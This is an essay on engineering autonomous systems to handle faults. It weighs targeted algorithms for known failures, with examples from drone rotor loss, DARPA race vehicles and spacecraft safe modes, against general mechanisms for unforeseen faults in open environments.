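# Failure-specific algorithms and general robustness mechanisms for unanticipated faults in autonomous systems

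## Two ways to prepare a machine for faults

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, deep-space probes and much of the software that keeps large networks running. Because no person is operating these systems when they fail, their designers have to decide in advance how they will respond. Designers can write a failure-specific algorithm, which responds to one identified way of failing and starts when signs of it appear. They can also build a general robustness mechanism, which limits or repairs the harm from many faults, including some the designers never considered. Most working machines contain some of each. The dispute is over whether the general mechanism eventually becomes unnecessary as engineers see more failures and write more algorithms for them.

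### A fence and a satellite

Much of the support for this argument comes from two stories. Anderson and Perlis told them briefly in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), and Anderson, Oates and colleagues added detail in *The metacognitive loop I* (2006).

The fence story comes from the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the Pentagon's research agency. One entry ran into a fence that its sensors could not detect. Its software had no obstacle on record, so it kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save the motors. Neither paper names the vehicle. The closest match in DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) is Team Caltech's entry, which veered off the course at mile 1.3, went through a fence, and then could not get back through it. Nagle's *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (2004) reproduces a DARPA note that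 also mentions a remote shutdown, which is consistent with the story. If this is the right vehicle, the published story omits that it had already gone through the fence once.

In the other story, controllers told a satellite to turn and examine a distant star but left out the command to turn back. The turn pointed its communications dish away from Earth, so the satellite could not receive a correction. The papers do not name this satellite either, and their accounts of its fate disagree, so the story is better read as an illustration than as a case history. In the 2005 paper, the satellite is lost. The 2006 paper also describes a loss, but in its account mission control waits months for the orbit to point the dish back at Earth. In 2008 the same group wrote that the orbit had eventually reoriented the satellite.

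A similar case occurred in 2023 with Voyager 2, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built and operates for NASA. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that on July 21, a planned series of commands accidentally pointed the probe's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe was more than 12 billion miles away and could neither receive commands nor send back data. It is programmed to reset its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on October 15. Controllers restored contact before then by sending what JPL called a "shout" from an antenna in Canberra, and data began arriving again on August 4.

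An engineer who hears about the fence and wants to prevent a repeat might write a failure-specific algorithm. If the wheels were under power, the position had not changed for five seconds and the forward sensors reported clear ground, the algorithm would diagnose a wire fence ahead. It would then draw a barrier across the map at the front bumper, reverse the vehicle ten metres and plan a route to the nearest gap.

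A general mechanism for the same vehicle would have no representation of a fence. It would use an expectation, a stated prediction about the system's own behaviour such as "I should be moving forward", and compare the distance covered with the distance the drive commands should have produced. A persistent shortfall is an anomaly, a mismatch between expectation and observation. In response, the vehicle would try simple remedies in turn: back up, approach on another line, recalibrate the sensors. If none worked, it would cut the motors and call for human help.

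Other vehicles in the 2004 race failed in ways that the more general mechanism would have detected and the fence algorithm would not have handled. According to DARPA's results, one vehicle got stuck on a football-sized rock. Another stopped on a steep hill, in gear and with its engine running, because it didn't apply enough throttle. A third left the route and sat still for 90 minutes, unable to find it again. The fence algorithm would not have helped any of them, and it might have made the vehicle on the rock search for a gap in a nonexistent fence. The expectation of forward progress would have flagged all three failures, but freeing the vehicles is harder. For example, backing up would not have given the vehicle on the hill the throttle it needed.

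For the satellite, the failure-specific algorithm checks every command sequence before it is sent. If a sequence turns the dish away from Earth and no later command turns it back, the algorithm adds a command to do so at the end of the observation. This takes almost no resources and loses no contact time.

Spacecraft engineers already had the general mechanism. Anderson and Perlis suggested that a satellite should expect frequent communication from Earth, and Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how Cassini, a probe that orbited Saturn, implemented this. An onboard timer counts down from a preset value, usually several days, and every command from Earth resets it. If the timer reaches zero, the software acts as though the spacecraft can no longer receive commands. It turns off non-essential equipment, points the main antenna at the Sun (from Saturn, nearly the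 direction of Earth), puts the radio into a known state and waits 15 hours for controllers to get through. It then tries the spare radio hardware, pausing five to seven hours after each group of changes, and finally switches to the backup computer. It repeats this sequence until a command arrives from Earth.

Morgan lists the problems this response covers: broken ground antennas, radio interference, failed hardware on the spacecraft, a pointing error, and a mistaken command that switches off a radio. The list covers the forgotten turn, although no step of the response refers to it. But recovering this way means days of silence, whereas the command check would have avoided any.

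### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual technical vocabulary, which distinguishes failures, errors and faults, though everyday speech runs them together. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, either a defect inside the system or something adverse that reaches it from outside.

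In the satellite story, the fault is the missing command, which lay dormant while the observation ran. The error is the state that followed, in which the dish pointed at the wrong part of the sky and no command in memory would move it. The failure is the loss of communication. Many errors never cause a failure, because the faulty part of the state goes unused or something overwrites it first. Nearly all the engineering in this field deals with the stage between an error and a failure.

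A failure mode is a describable way in which a system stops doing what it should, such as "no signal at all" or "powered but not moving." Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by its written specification, so a machine can follow its specification exactly and still fail, like the satellite that carried out every command it received.

Brittleness is the tendency to fail badly when conditions differ only slightly from those the designers had in mind. Anderson and Perlis called it "arguably the single most important problem in AI". A brittle system may be excellent within its limits, but its performance drops sharply at the edge of them. For a vehicle designed to drive on desert roads, a fence too thin for its sensors to detect is only slightly outside those limits.

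An unanticipated fault, as the term is used here, is one for which the designers prepared no specific response, either because they did not foresee it or because they judged it negligible. How often a machine meets such faults depends on where it works. In an open environment, nobody can fully specify the relevant objects, events and combinations before deployment. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a group of drones carrying medical supplies to places with poor roads. Flying conditions and the radio links between drones change, new drones may join during operation, someone may attack the network, and the patients' priorities can shift quickly. The paper describes the possible disturbances as numerous and "possibly unanticipated".

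### Trigger, response and time of knowledge

A mechanism can be "specific" or "general" in several senses, and arguments on this subject often mix them up. It helps to ask separately how specific the trigger is, how specific the response is, and when the knowledge behind them was acquired.

A specific trigger can set off a general response. Cassini's power system monitors for one condition, a supply voltage that stays below a set threshold for longer than a set time. When that happens, the software first makes a targeted repair by isolating the generators, shedding load and restoring power to essential equipment. It then runs Safe Mode, a general-purpose routine on most JPL spacecraft, which switches off inessential equipment, puts the hardware in a safe state, stops the current command sequence and leaves the diagnosis to people on the ground.

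By contrast, Voyager 2's periodic reset has a very broad trigger and a narrow response. It runs on schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, and it only points the antenna at Earth. This corrects a bad orientation from any cause but would not fix a dead receiver.

Mechanisms also differ in when the knowledge they use is acquired. Bagchi and colleagues divide the field into resilience by design, which prepares a system for a large set of quantifiable disturbances, and resilience by reaction, which helps it recover at run time. They add that the two intertwine, because designers can build the reaction in. Cassini's timer, for example, acts in flight, but engineers wrote every step of the response, and the spacecraft learns nothing from using it. Anderson and Perlis describe a dialogue program that did learn in operation. It took typed orders for moving trains, and when a user asked it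 to send "the Metro" to Boston, it detected a word it did not know and asked what the word meant. Told that it was another name for the Metroliner, the program carried out the order. Its designers had programmed it to ask, but it learned the meaning of "the Metro" in operation and could use that fact again.

A patch that engineers send after a breakdown also contains knowledge that the engineers, rather than the machine, gained during operation. Avižienis and colleagues class such patches as maintenance because they need an outside agent, and keep the term fault tolerance for what the system does unaided.

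A response triggered by a symptom rather than a specific cause may work even for a fault that nobody foresaw, because an unanticipated cause may still produce an anticipated symptom. In January 2020, Voyager 2 failed to complete a routine full rotation that calibrates its magnetic instrument. Discover's *NASA Recovers Function on Voyager 2 Spacecraft After Minor Glitch* reported that an automatic fail-safe had put the probe into a low-power mode, although NASA did not yet know what had caused the malfunction. Engineers then switched off one of the high-power systems and turned the science instruments back on, according to JPL's *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations*.

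Shared symptoms complicate targeted repair, though. Avižienis and colleagues point out that independent faults sometimes lead to errors that the available detectors cannot tell apart. The system must then diagnose the fault further before it can safely use a response meant for only one of them, but it can immediately use a response that suits them all.

Some faults produce no symptom that anyone thought to watch for. In the 2004 race, Axion Racing's vehicle circled the wrong way in the start area until officials removed it. A monitor that checked only for forward motion would not have detected the problem.

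### Replacement or addition

The argument for failure-specific algorithms is that after a failure, engineers know which signs came first and what would have helped. They can then write a fast response, test it against the recorded event, and predict what it will do. General mechanisms are slower and less precise, and sometimes they are not available at all. Morgan gives two examples from Cassini. If a valve failed to close after a pressurising task, the tank pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the measurements arrived on Earth, more than an hour away by radio, so asking Earth for help would be useless. If the whole spacecraft lost power, the computer that runs Safe Mode would be off, so Safe Mode could not run without a response designed specifically for power loss.

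General mechanisms also depend on foresight. Avižienis and colleagues stress that the faults a system can tolerate depend on its designers' assumptions about faults, which can be wrong. For example, a timer that responds to silence from Earth exists only because someone decided to measure that silence. On this view, a general mechanism just covers a longer list of anticipated faults, and the sensible course is to keep extending the list. As engineers added an algorithm after each incident, the remaining failures would become rarer, until a general mechanism's false alarms and needless stops would do more harm than the mechanism prevents.

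Anderson and colleagues answer that designers have tried building in all the solutions beforehand and that the strategy has "repeatedly, and often spectacularly, failed". Their evidence is thin. They cite the fence and the satellite, but a single added rule would have dealt with either, and nobody counted the failures that built-in solutions had prevented. Their argument for monitoring the machine's performance rather than the world is much stronger. The world is vast and changing, and a designer cannot know in advance which parts of it will matter. The machine is small by comparison, and its designers know what good performance looks like. A performance monitor will register any change in the world that harms performance, and other changes can usually be ignored. So a designer who could never list everything that might stop a vehicle can still specify that it should be moving. Their proposal,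 the metacognitive loop, has a system note anomalies in its performance, assess them and guide a repair into place.

According to the 2006 paper, a system would ideally have specific solutions for specific violations of its expectations, along with more generic strategies for novel problems. JPL's spacecraft follow much the same plan, with an under-voltage routine for one emergency and Safe Mode as the general fallback. A recent JPL poster, however, calls the laboratory's current fault-protection architecture "not sustainable" as missions demand more autonomy, and proposes a way to test newer methods that diagnose faults from a model of the hardware. So hardly anyone objects to writing algorithms for known failures; the disagreement is over whether they can replace a general mechanism. Anderson and Perlis granted in 2005 that designers may often be able to anticipate a system's problems and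 build in specific mechanisms for them, but doubted that this would be the most effective strategy in the long run. Showing that each new algorithm beats the general mechanism on the failure it was written for would not be enough to refute them. Failures without their own algorithm would also have to become so rare or so mild that a machine could do without any defence against them.

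## The case for a targeted algorithm once a failure is known

The fence algorithm and the satellite command check would each have dealt with their own failure faster than a general mechanism could. There are reasons to expect the same of most failures that engineers understand, and they make an argument with four premises:

1. Knowing the fault adds information. An engineer who knows that a particular part has stopped working also knows what the machine can still do.
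2. A response that uses correct information can do at least as well as one that must ignore it.
3. Engineers can test a narrow response thoroughly, and sometimes they can prove that it works.
4. Generality costs something in performance, computation or false alarms.

The conclusion is that a known failure deserves its own algorithm.

The second premise is close to a theorem. Suppose a designer must choose a single response, *g*, for every fault. A designer who knows which fault has occurred can choose the least harmful response to it, and will do at least as well because *g* is still an option.

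Engineers mostly support the fourth premise by appealing to experience. The MIT computer scientist Sussman observed in *Building Robust Systems* (2007) that it is difficult to design "a mechanism of general utility" that does any particular job very well, which is why most engineered systems do one specific job. A mechanism that accepts a wide range of inputs has to do more work to reach the same result as one specialised to a single input. Sussman also grants that special properties of special mechanisms are usually easier to prove than general properties of general ones, which supports the third premise. He nevertheless thinks generality is worth these disadvantages.

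Small drones are a good test of the argument because engineers have built both failure-specific algorithms and general robustness mechanisms to handle the loss of a rotor.

### Why a quadrotor that loses a rotor has to spin

A quadrotor has four propellers, each with its own motor, at the ends of four arms. Propellers 1 and 3, on opposite arms, turn one way, while 2 and 4 turn the other. Each propeller produces an upward thrust and also twists the body against its own direction of rotation, with a torque proportional to the thrust. If *f*1 to *f*4 are the thrusts, *l* is the arm length and *k* is the ratio of twist to thrust, the controller has four quantities to set:

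- total thrust: *f*1 + *f*2 + *f*3 + *f*4
- roll torque, which tips the craft sideways: *l*(*f*2 − *f*4)
- pitch torque, which tips it forwards or backwards: *l*(*f*3 − *f*1)
- yaw torque, which turns it about its vertical axis: *k*(*f*1 − *f*2 + *f*3 − *f*4)

A quadrocopter needs all four rotors to control thrust, roll, pitch and yaw independently. If rotor 4 stops while the craft is hovering, rotor 2, on the opposite side, will tip it over unless the controller shuts that rotor down as well. Rotors 1 and 3 must then carry the whole weight. They turn the same way, so their torques add together and spin the body faster until air drag balances them. For the half-kilogram craft that Mueller and D'Andrea flew in *Stability and control of a quadrocopter* (2014), the equations give a spin rate of about 30 radians per second, or nearly five turns a second. Running rotor 2 hard enough to stop the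 spin would flip the craft, so the controller stops controlling yaw so that it can still control roll and pitch.

Earlier researchers had accepted that the vehicle would spin. Mueller and D'Andrea added a way to choose how much thrust the third working rotor, rotor 2, contributes. Gyroscopic effects in the spinning body can balance the roll torque from rotor 2, so it can carry part of the load. The calculated spin falls to about 20 radians per second when rotor 2 produces half as much thrust as each of the other two working rotors.

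The craft can still control its position because it turns about an axis fixed in its own body. Over each turn the sideways parts of the thrust average out, leaving a net force along that axis. The craft hovers when the axis is upright and moves sideways when it tilts. One control loop, running 50 times a second, uses the position error to calculate where the axis should point. A second loop, running 1,000 times a second, adjusts the three thrusts to point it there.

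In the flight test, the researchers disabled propeller 4 while the craft hovered at two metres. The craft first used only the remaining opposite pair of propellers to build up a spin. After 0.62 seconds the spin passed 10 radians per second and the new controller took over. The craft steadied itself near its original position, moved one metre sideways on command and landed softly. It also flew on two opposite propellers, but about 2.4 metres off its target height. Flight on one propeller worked only in a simulation that doubled the motor's maximum thrust, and the researchers left the loss of two adjacent propellers for later work.

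The paper also left fault detection for later, but Robohub's *Quadrocopter failsafe algorithm* (2013), by Mueller, describes a demonstration that included it. The team mounted a propeller without its nut, so it shook loose in flight. The system detected the loss, recovered and flew back to where it had been. Until then, a multirotor could survive such a loss only by carrying extra rotors, whose weight reduces the payload. The algorithm needed no new hardware, which is much of the appeal of a targeted fix.

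### Finding the failed rotor in time

Control engineers call this approach active fault-tolerant control. The system detects and identifies a fault during operation, then changes its controller to suit. Passive fault-tolerant control instead uses a single fixed controller that is robust enough to cope without a diagnosis. For a lost rotor, the active approach is the failure-specific algorithm and the passive one is a general mechanism, at least across rotor faults.

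An active controller can need very little information about a failure. *Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotor Fault-Tolerant Control* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that repeatedly predicts the craft's motion one second ahead and picks the best thrusts within each rotor's limits. When a rotor fails, the software sets that rotor's maximum thrust to zero and stops penalising yaw errors. In 200 simulations, the craft started with a dead rotor and a random orientation, sometimes nearly upside down, and this controller recovered every time. An earlier fault-tolerant controller that ignored thrust limits recovered in 85. The comparison shows that a targeted algorithm can perform poorly, but it doesn't measure the value of a diagnosis, because both controllers were designed for a lost rotor. The second premise is about the best response that correct information allows, which engineers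 may not find.

Nan and colleagues also sidestepped detection by sending the number of the failed rotor straight to the controller. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, built the detectors too, with a separate test for each kind of fault and stage of flight:

- For a stopped motor, the software compares measured speed with commanded speed and declares a failure when the ratio falls to 0.2 or below.
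- A motor that has lost its propeller may still turn at the right speed, so the software estimates the missing thrust from the craft's motion. It declares a failure when the loss exceeds 80 percent of the rotor's maximum.
- During take-off, a healthy craft should rise straight up, so a sharp sideways acceleration identifies the failed rotor.

In simulation, the team compared these detectors with an existing detector that uses the same method throughout. They paired the existing detector with a predictive controller. Each hovering and path-following result comes from 20 flights.

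| Stage and fault | Separate detectors: delay and result | Single detector: delay and result |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering, propeller lost | 0.105 s, 100% recovered | 0.216 s, 100% recovered |
| Hovering, motor stopped | 0.032 s, 100% recovered | 0.207 s, 100% recovered |
| Following a path, propeller lost | 0.184 s, 90% recovered | 0.253 s, 60% recovered |
| Following a path, motor stopped | 0.028 s, 100% recovered | 0.225 s, 70% recovered |
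| Take-off, propeller lost | 0.020 s, flew | 0.195 s, crashed |
| Take-off, motor stopped | 0.020 s, flew | 0.190 s, crashed |

How quickly a fault must be diagnosed depends on what the craft is doing. A delay of about a fifth of a second did no harm in a hover, often caused a crash on a moving path, and always caused one at take-off, when the craft had no height to lose. Neither system missed a fault or raised a false alarm in the hovering and path-following tests, so the craft using the slower system probably crashed because the correct diagnosis came too late.

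The real flights went less smoothly. An operator jammed a hovering craft's propeller with a wooden stick, stopping the motor. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds, but the craft still fell from 1.0 metre to 0.45 metres before climbing back, spinning at 11 radians per second. Zhou and colleagues had fitted small plates to the landing gear to slow the spin so that the laser scanner could still map the surroundings. With one propeller disabled, the craft then flew around a room for about a minute while someone moved the obstacles. It also crossed a patch of forest with gaps less than a metre wide.

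The diagnosis helps with route planning as well as balance. Once the software detects a failure, the route planner lowers its acceleration limit, based on the cautious assumption that the rotor opposite the failed one also contributes nothing. Without the diagnosis, the planner could choose a path that the damaged craft couldn't follow.

### A guarantee for one dead rotor

Tests cover only the flights that someone tried. Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) prove a stronger result in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* for a quadrotor that must follow a set path with one failed rotor.

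The path is defined as the line where two surfaces meet. For a horizontal circle, the distance error is zero at the right distance from the centre and the height error is zero at the right height, so the craft is on the path when both are zero. Differentiating the height error twice with respect to time gives an equation containing the total thrust, which the controller can solve for the thrust that brings the error to zero. Differentiating the distance error and the progress along the path four times each gives two more equations, which determine the two torques that the craft can still set independently. The errors then follow linear equations whose solutions shrink exponentially.

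A craft close enough to the path therefore converges to it. A craft already on the path and moving along it stays there, and its yaw motion remains bounded. In the accompanying simulation, a three-kilogram craft flying around a circle with a five-metre radius lost a rotor at 20 seconds and stayed on the circle.

This proof gives the kind of assurance that the third premise promises, which would be hard to get for a mechanism meant to cope with anything. But it covers only the complete failure of one rotor, and it assumes a reliable fault detector, an instantaneous switch to the three-rotor controller, no wind and no upper limit on thrust. The craft that Zhou and colleagues hit with a stick dropped by more than half a metre, despite a detection delay of at most 27 milliseconds. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the flight didn't meet its conditions, but a craft in trouble outside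 an experiment may not meet them either.

### Flying without a diagnosis

*Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (Ke, Cai and Quan, 2022) extends the passive approach to the loss of up to three rotors. The controller compares the thrust and torques it commanded with those implied by the craft's motion, treats the difference as a disturbance and compensates for it without identifying which rotor has failed. The paper gives each rotor a health value between 0 (dead) and 1 (sound). The disturbance depends on all four values, but the controller can estimate its total effect without calculating any of them.

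The controller also gives up yaw control without a special command. When the rotors can't produce all the thrust and torque required, it chooses the rotor thrusts that minimise a weighted sum of squared shortfalls. Roll and pitch torque have a weight of 20, total thrust 1 and yaw torque 0.01, so the controller gives up yaw first. The same controller, with the same settings, flies the craft before and after the failure.

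The team flew a 0.72-kilogram quadrotor outdoors, using only satellite positioning and onboard sensors. They stopped one rotor, two adjacent rotors, two opposite rotors and three rotors, testing each case once in a hover and once under position control. The craft stayed in the air every time. The 2014 work tested the loss of three rotors only in simulation, with a stronger motor than the real craft had.

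Control was rougher than in the best active systems. After losing one rotor, the craft spun at about 23 radians per second and overshot its position by up to 10 metres. With two opposite rotors or three rotors gone, it spun at about 42 radians per second, and its control of position weakened as more rotors stopped. Zhou and colleagues report errors of at most about a third of a metre when a motor stopped while the aircraft was following a moving path. However, the aircraft, sensors and conditions differed, so the diagnosis can't account for the whole gap.

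These papers directly compare the two approaches only at take-off, not in ordinary forward flight. Zhou and colleagues simulated a take-off with the passive controller, and the aircraft crashed with either fault. However, they were testing a rival's method, and Ke and colleagues had stopped the first rotor in flight, with height to spare.

The passive controller handles many rotor failures without fault information, but its designers still had to anticipate those failures. They assumed that the fault would be a loss of thrust from rotors in a known layout. A faulty gyroscope could corrupt the estimated disturbance, because the estimate is based on measured motion. The controller can't cope with two or three lost rotors unless the craft is already spinning, so it suits rotors that fail one after another. Even then, it can't survive the loss of some adjacent pairs, because its corrections slow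 the spin that keeps the craft stable. The designers also mounted the flight controller at an angle of 43 degrees so that the expected spin would not exceed the range of its gyroscope.

### Wrong diagnoses and conflicting fixes

Information about a failure helps only if it is correct. Nan and colleagues' controller sets the maximum thrust of the rotor diagnosed as failed to zero. If the detector picked a healthy rotor by mistake, the controller would stop using it, leaving the craft with two working rotors. If those two were adjacent, the craft would be in the situation that the 2014 work left unsolved.

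How accurate a diagnosis must be depends on how much harm a wrong one causes. Let *T* be the harm when the targeted response meets the right fault, *W* the harm when it meets the wrong one, and *G* the harm under the general response. If *G* is between *T* and *W*, the targeted response does less harm on average only when the probability of a correct diagnosis is greater than (*W* − *G*) / (*W* − *T*). With illustrative values of *T* = 1, *W* = 21 and *G* = 3, the diagnosis must be right more than 90 percent of the time. The perfect detection scores above come from 20 simulated flights per condition, which is too few to rule out an error rate as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

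A late diagnosis is easier to handle, because another controller can fly the craft in the meantime. Ke and colleagues propose their passive controller as a "Plan B" for when fault information is late or wrong. A targeted algorithm with this backup depends on a general mechanism to keep the craft in the air until the diagnosis is ready.

Fixes can conflict even when each fault is diagnosed correctly. The fix for a dead rotor 4 relies mainly on rotors 1 and 3, and the fix for a dead rotor 1 relies mainly on rotors 2 and 4. If rotors 1 and 4 have both stopped, each fix depends on a stopped rotor. Running one after the other doesn't help, so the engineers need a third algorithm for the pair. Zhou and colleagues list the loss of two rotors among the cases their system does not handle, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of single faults.

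Detectors can conflict too. Sideways acceleration is a sign of failure during take-off but a normal part of following a curved path. The take-off test is safe only if another part of the software reliably identifies the stage of flight, which adds another possible source of error.

### What generality costs

The detection times in the table are the best evidence here that general mechanisms sacrifice some performance, since separate detectors were faster in every case. But a targeted algorithm doesn't necessarily need little computation. The predictive controller that recovered in all 200 trials took an average of 6.4 milliseconds per step, against 0.011 milliseconds for the controller that recovered in 85. Both were targeted at rotor loss, so the extra computation came from planning ahead with a detailed model of the damaged craft.

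Using many targeted algorithms can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose a machine has 100 detectors, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a given trip. At least one will give a false alarm on nearly one trip in ten. Even if each algorithm passed its own tests, together they may interrupt the machine more often than a single general monitor would.

General controllers are improving as well. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one that infers the properties of an unfamiliar craft during flight, without retraining. In simulations where rotors partially lost effectiveness, it succeeded in 95 percent of trials with a typical position error of 0.129 metres, compared with 86 percent and 0.153 metres for existing adaptation methods. The reported comparison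 is with other adaptive methods, so it doesn't show how much a targeted controller would have improved performance.

Sussman accepts that generality is expensive but argues that engineers should design for it anyway. Software built for one job needs replacing when the job changes, and he thinks the resulting disasters, redesigns and lost opportunities probably cost far more than a robust design would. He gives no figures, so this is a judgement. Still, he corrects the usual comparison, which judges the two mechanisms only on the job that the narrow one was built for.

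Sussman's objection to relying on proof is stronger. If engineers may use a mechanism only where they have proved that it works, they have a reason to make each part as narrow as possible, because narrow parts are easier to prove correct. The machine then cannot respond to conditions outside those limits. Sussman wants an autopilot to make a "good-faith attempt" to fly an aeroplane damaged in a way that its designer never anticipated. He still regards proofs as essential for some critical components, but he opposes a rule that forbids any use of a method beyond its proven range, even "on a tight leash".

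### Best for one failure and sufficient for all

Engineers should normally write a targeted algorithm for a failure when they understand it, can diagnose it reliably and in time, and have tested the response. For example, if a drone fails at take-off and has no fast detector for that specific failure, it may hit the ground before a more general mechanism can help.

But that conclusion is about the best response to one failure at a time. None of the four premises covers failures that are not on the list, so the argument can't show that a collection of algorithms would be sufficient for every failure the machine is likely to meet. In the drone example, the active system that Zhou and colleagues built is probably the better choice for a single lost rotor, but it can't handle the loss of two. The passive controller is less precise, but it has kept a craft flying on one rotor.

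A general mechanism can therefore be worth having even if a targeted algorithm outperforms it in every comparison. Its value comes from the failures that have no algorithm of their own, and equals the sum of each failure's frequency multiplied by the harm the mechanism would prevent each time. The mechanism is worth keeping as long as that total outweighs its drawbacks. Each new targeted algorithm removes one failure's contribution from the sum, or most of that contribution if the diagnosis sometimes fails. How quickly the total shrinks depends on how many failures remain unlisted, how often they occur and how much damage they do. A drone's perfect recovery from a lost rotor is not evidence about any of these.

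## Why failures in an open environment cannot all be listed

Engineers need not wait for a machine to fail before they start listing its failures. The standard way to make a list in advance is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team works through the parts of a design and asks how each could go wrong. For a small robot that delivers parcels along pavements, the team would proceed roughly as follows:

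1. Divide the robot into components and write down what each one is for.
2. List the failure modes of each component, such as "no signal" or "wrong signal".
3. Trace each failure mode to its effect on the robot and on the delivery.
4. Record the likely causes and any existing means of detecting the problem.
5. Score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores.
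6. Change the design or write a response for the failure modes with the highest products, then score them again.

A few rows of the resulting table might look like this, with illustrative scores:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range sensor reports clear ground when something is ahead | Robot hits a pedestrian | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
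| Wheel counter freezes | Robot misjudges its position | 6 | 3 | 4 | 72 |
| Lid latch does not lock | Someone takes the parcel | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Drive motor stops | Robot stalls on a crossing | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 |

The range sensor ranks highest even though it fails least often, because its failure is severe and hard to detect. The team might write an algorithm that compares the sensor's readings with the camera's and slows the robot when they disagree. FMEA is therefore a good source of failure-specific algorithms, and engineers can use it before anything has gone wrong.

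Like several other traditional methods, FMEA involves splitting a system into parts, studying them separately and combining the results. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this works only if each part operates independently and behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and engineers can examine the remaining interactions in pairs. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough. Systems that depend on software often don't, and their parts can cause an accident together even when each part meets its requirements.

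They attribute the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to a combination of this kind. When sensors on its legs signalled touchdown, the software had to shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false touchdown signals, which was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The developers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A careful FMEA might have caught the problem, since a false signal is an ordinary failure mode for a sensor. But an analyst looking for broken parts could easily have missed it, because the sensors were sound and the noise was normal.

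Better analysis would close some gaps like this one. There are three separate reasons to doubt that it could close them all.

### Conditions without end

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used the term "qualification problem" for the difficulty of stating every condition that an action needs in order to succeed. In one of his examples, crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. However long the list becomes, someone can think of another condition. The same is true of an instruction as simple as "drive to number 12". The robot needs charge in its battery and grip under its wheels, the gate must be open, the pavement must not be wet concrete, and no child can be sitting on the robot's lid.

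Logicians responded with non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it on learning of an exception. Perlis (2010), in *BICA and Beyond*, describes how exceptions can have their own exceptions. Birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, but a penguin fitted with a propeller is an exception to that. Perlis sees this work as one form of the temptation to build in a response to each anomaly, which he calls "doomed to failure, if on its own". Nobody can know in advance which exceptions the world contains, so people or machines have to find them through experience.

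Perlis does grant that a formal account of an exception can be very useful once someone has learned of it. But he objects that such accounts leave open what to do when the next unlearned anomaly appears.

A default rule avoids part of the problem by letting the robot set off on the assumption that nothing unusual will interfere, without checking an endless list. But the assumption doesn't help once something does interfere. The qualification problem therefore gives good reason to expect gaps in any list. It doesn't show how much those gaps matter, and Perlis doesn't measure how often any particular machine meets something unexpected.

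### Faults in combination

Even a short list of single faults produces a very long list of combinations. Suppose a robot has 100 components and each can fail in three ways, which makes 300 single faults. Two components can be chosen in 4,950 ways, each with nine combinations of failure modes, which makes 44,550 pairs of faults. For three components, the total is 161,700 × 27, or 4,365,900. In general, if *n* components have *m* failure modes each, *k* of them can fail together in C(*n*, *k*) × *m*^*k* ways, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* components from *n*.

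An engineer who spent ten minutes on each case would need 50 hours for the single faults. At 2,000 working hours a year, the pairs would take nearly four years and the triples more than 360. A simulator can test millions of combinations much faster, but only combinations of faults that someone has modelled.

The usual reply is that most of these combinations are too unlikely to matter. Suppose each fault has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring on a given trip, independently of the others. A single fault would then occur about once in 33 trips, a pair about once in 2,200 and a triple about once in 230,000. At those rates, it makes sense to write algorithms only for the single faults and perhaps the worst pairs.

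Faults are often not independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system that opened valves to clear smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system. Multiplying the chance of a battery malfunction by the chance of losing the smoke system would have badly underestimated the risk, because one caused the other.

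Conditions outside the machine add more combinations. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road safety regulator, lists 210 variables for describing driving scenarios, many of them drawn from records of fatal crashes. These variables form 21,945 pairs and more than 1.5 million triples. Becker and colleagues expect that the list could grow.

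### Changes after the list is made

A complete list of possible failures could later become incomplete. Leveson and Thomas give an example involving car ferries in coastal Washington state. A local rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so nobody could drive the cars ashore. No part had broken, but the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. Anyone who had listed the system's possible failures before the company installed the devices would have had little reason to include this one.

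The car industry now plans for changes after a product goes on sale. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) includes a clause on what manufacturers should do once customers are using a driving function, including monitoring incidents in the field. The 2019 version had no such clause. A 2021 draft of the standard notes that a gap in a specification may be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life. Monitoring lets engineers extend their list, but only after a new condition has appeared, and often only after it has caused trouble.

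This argument is weaker where someone controls the surroundings. A warehouse manager can keep the layout constant, exclude other vehicles and require a safety review before anything changes. No one has this control over a pavement, so the delivery robot's designers would have to keep revising their list of failures for as long as the robot was in use.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

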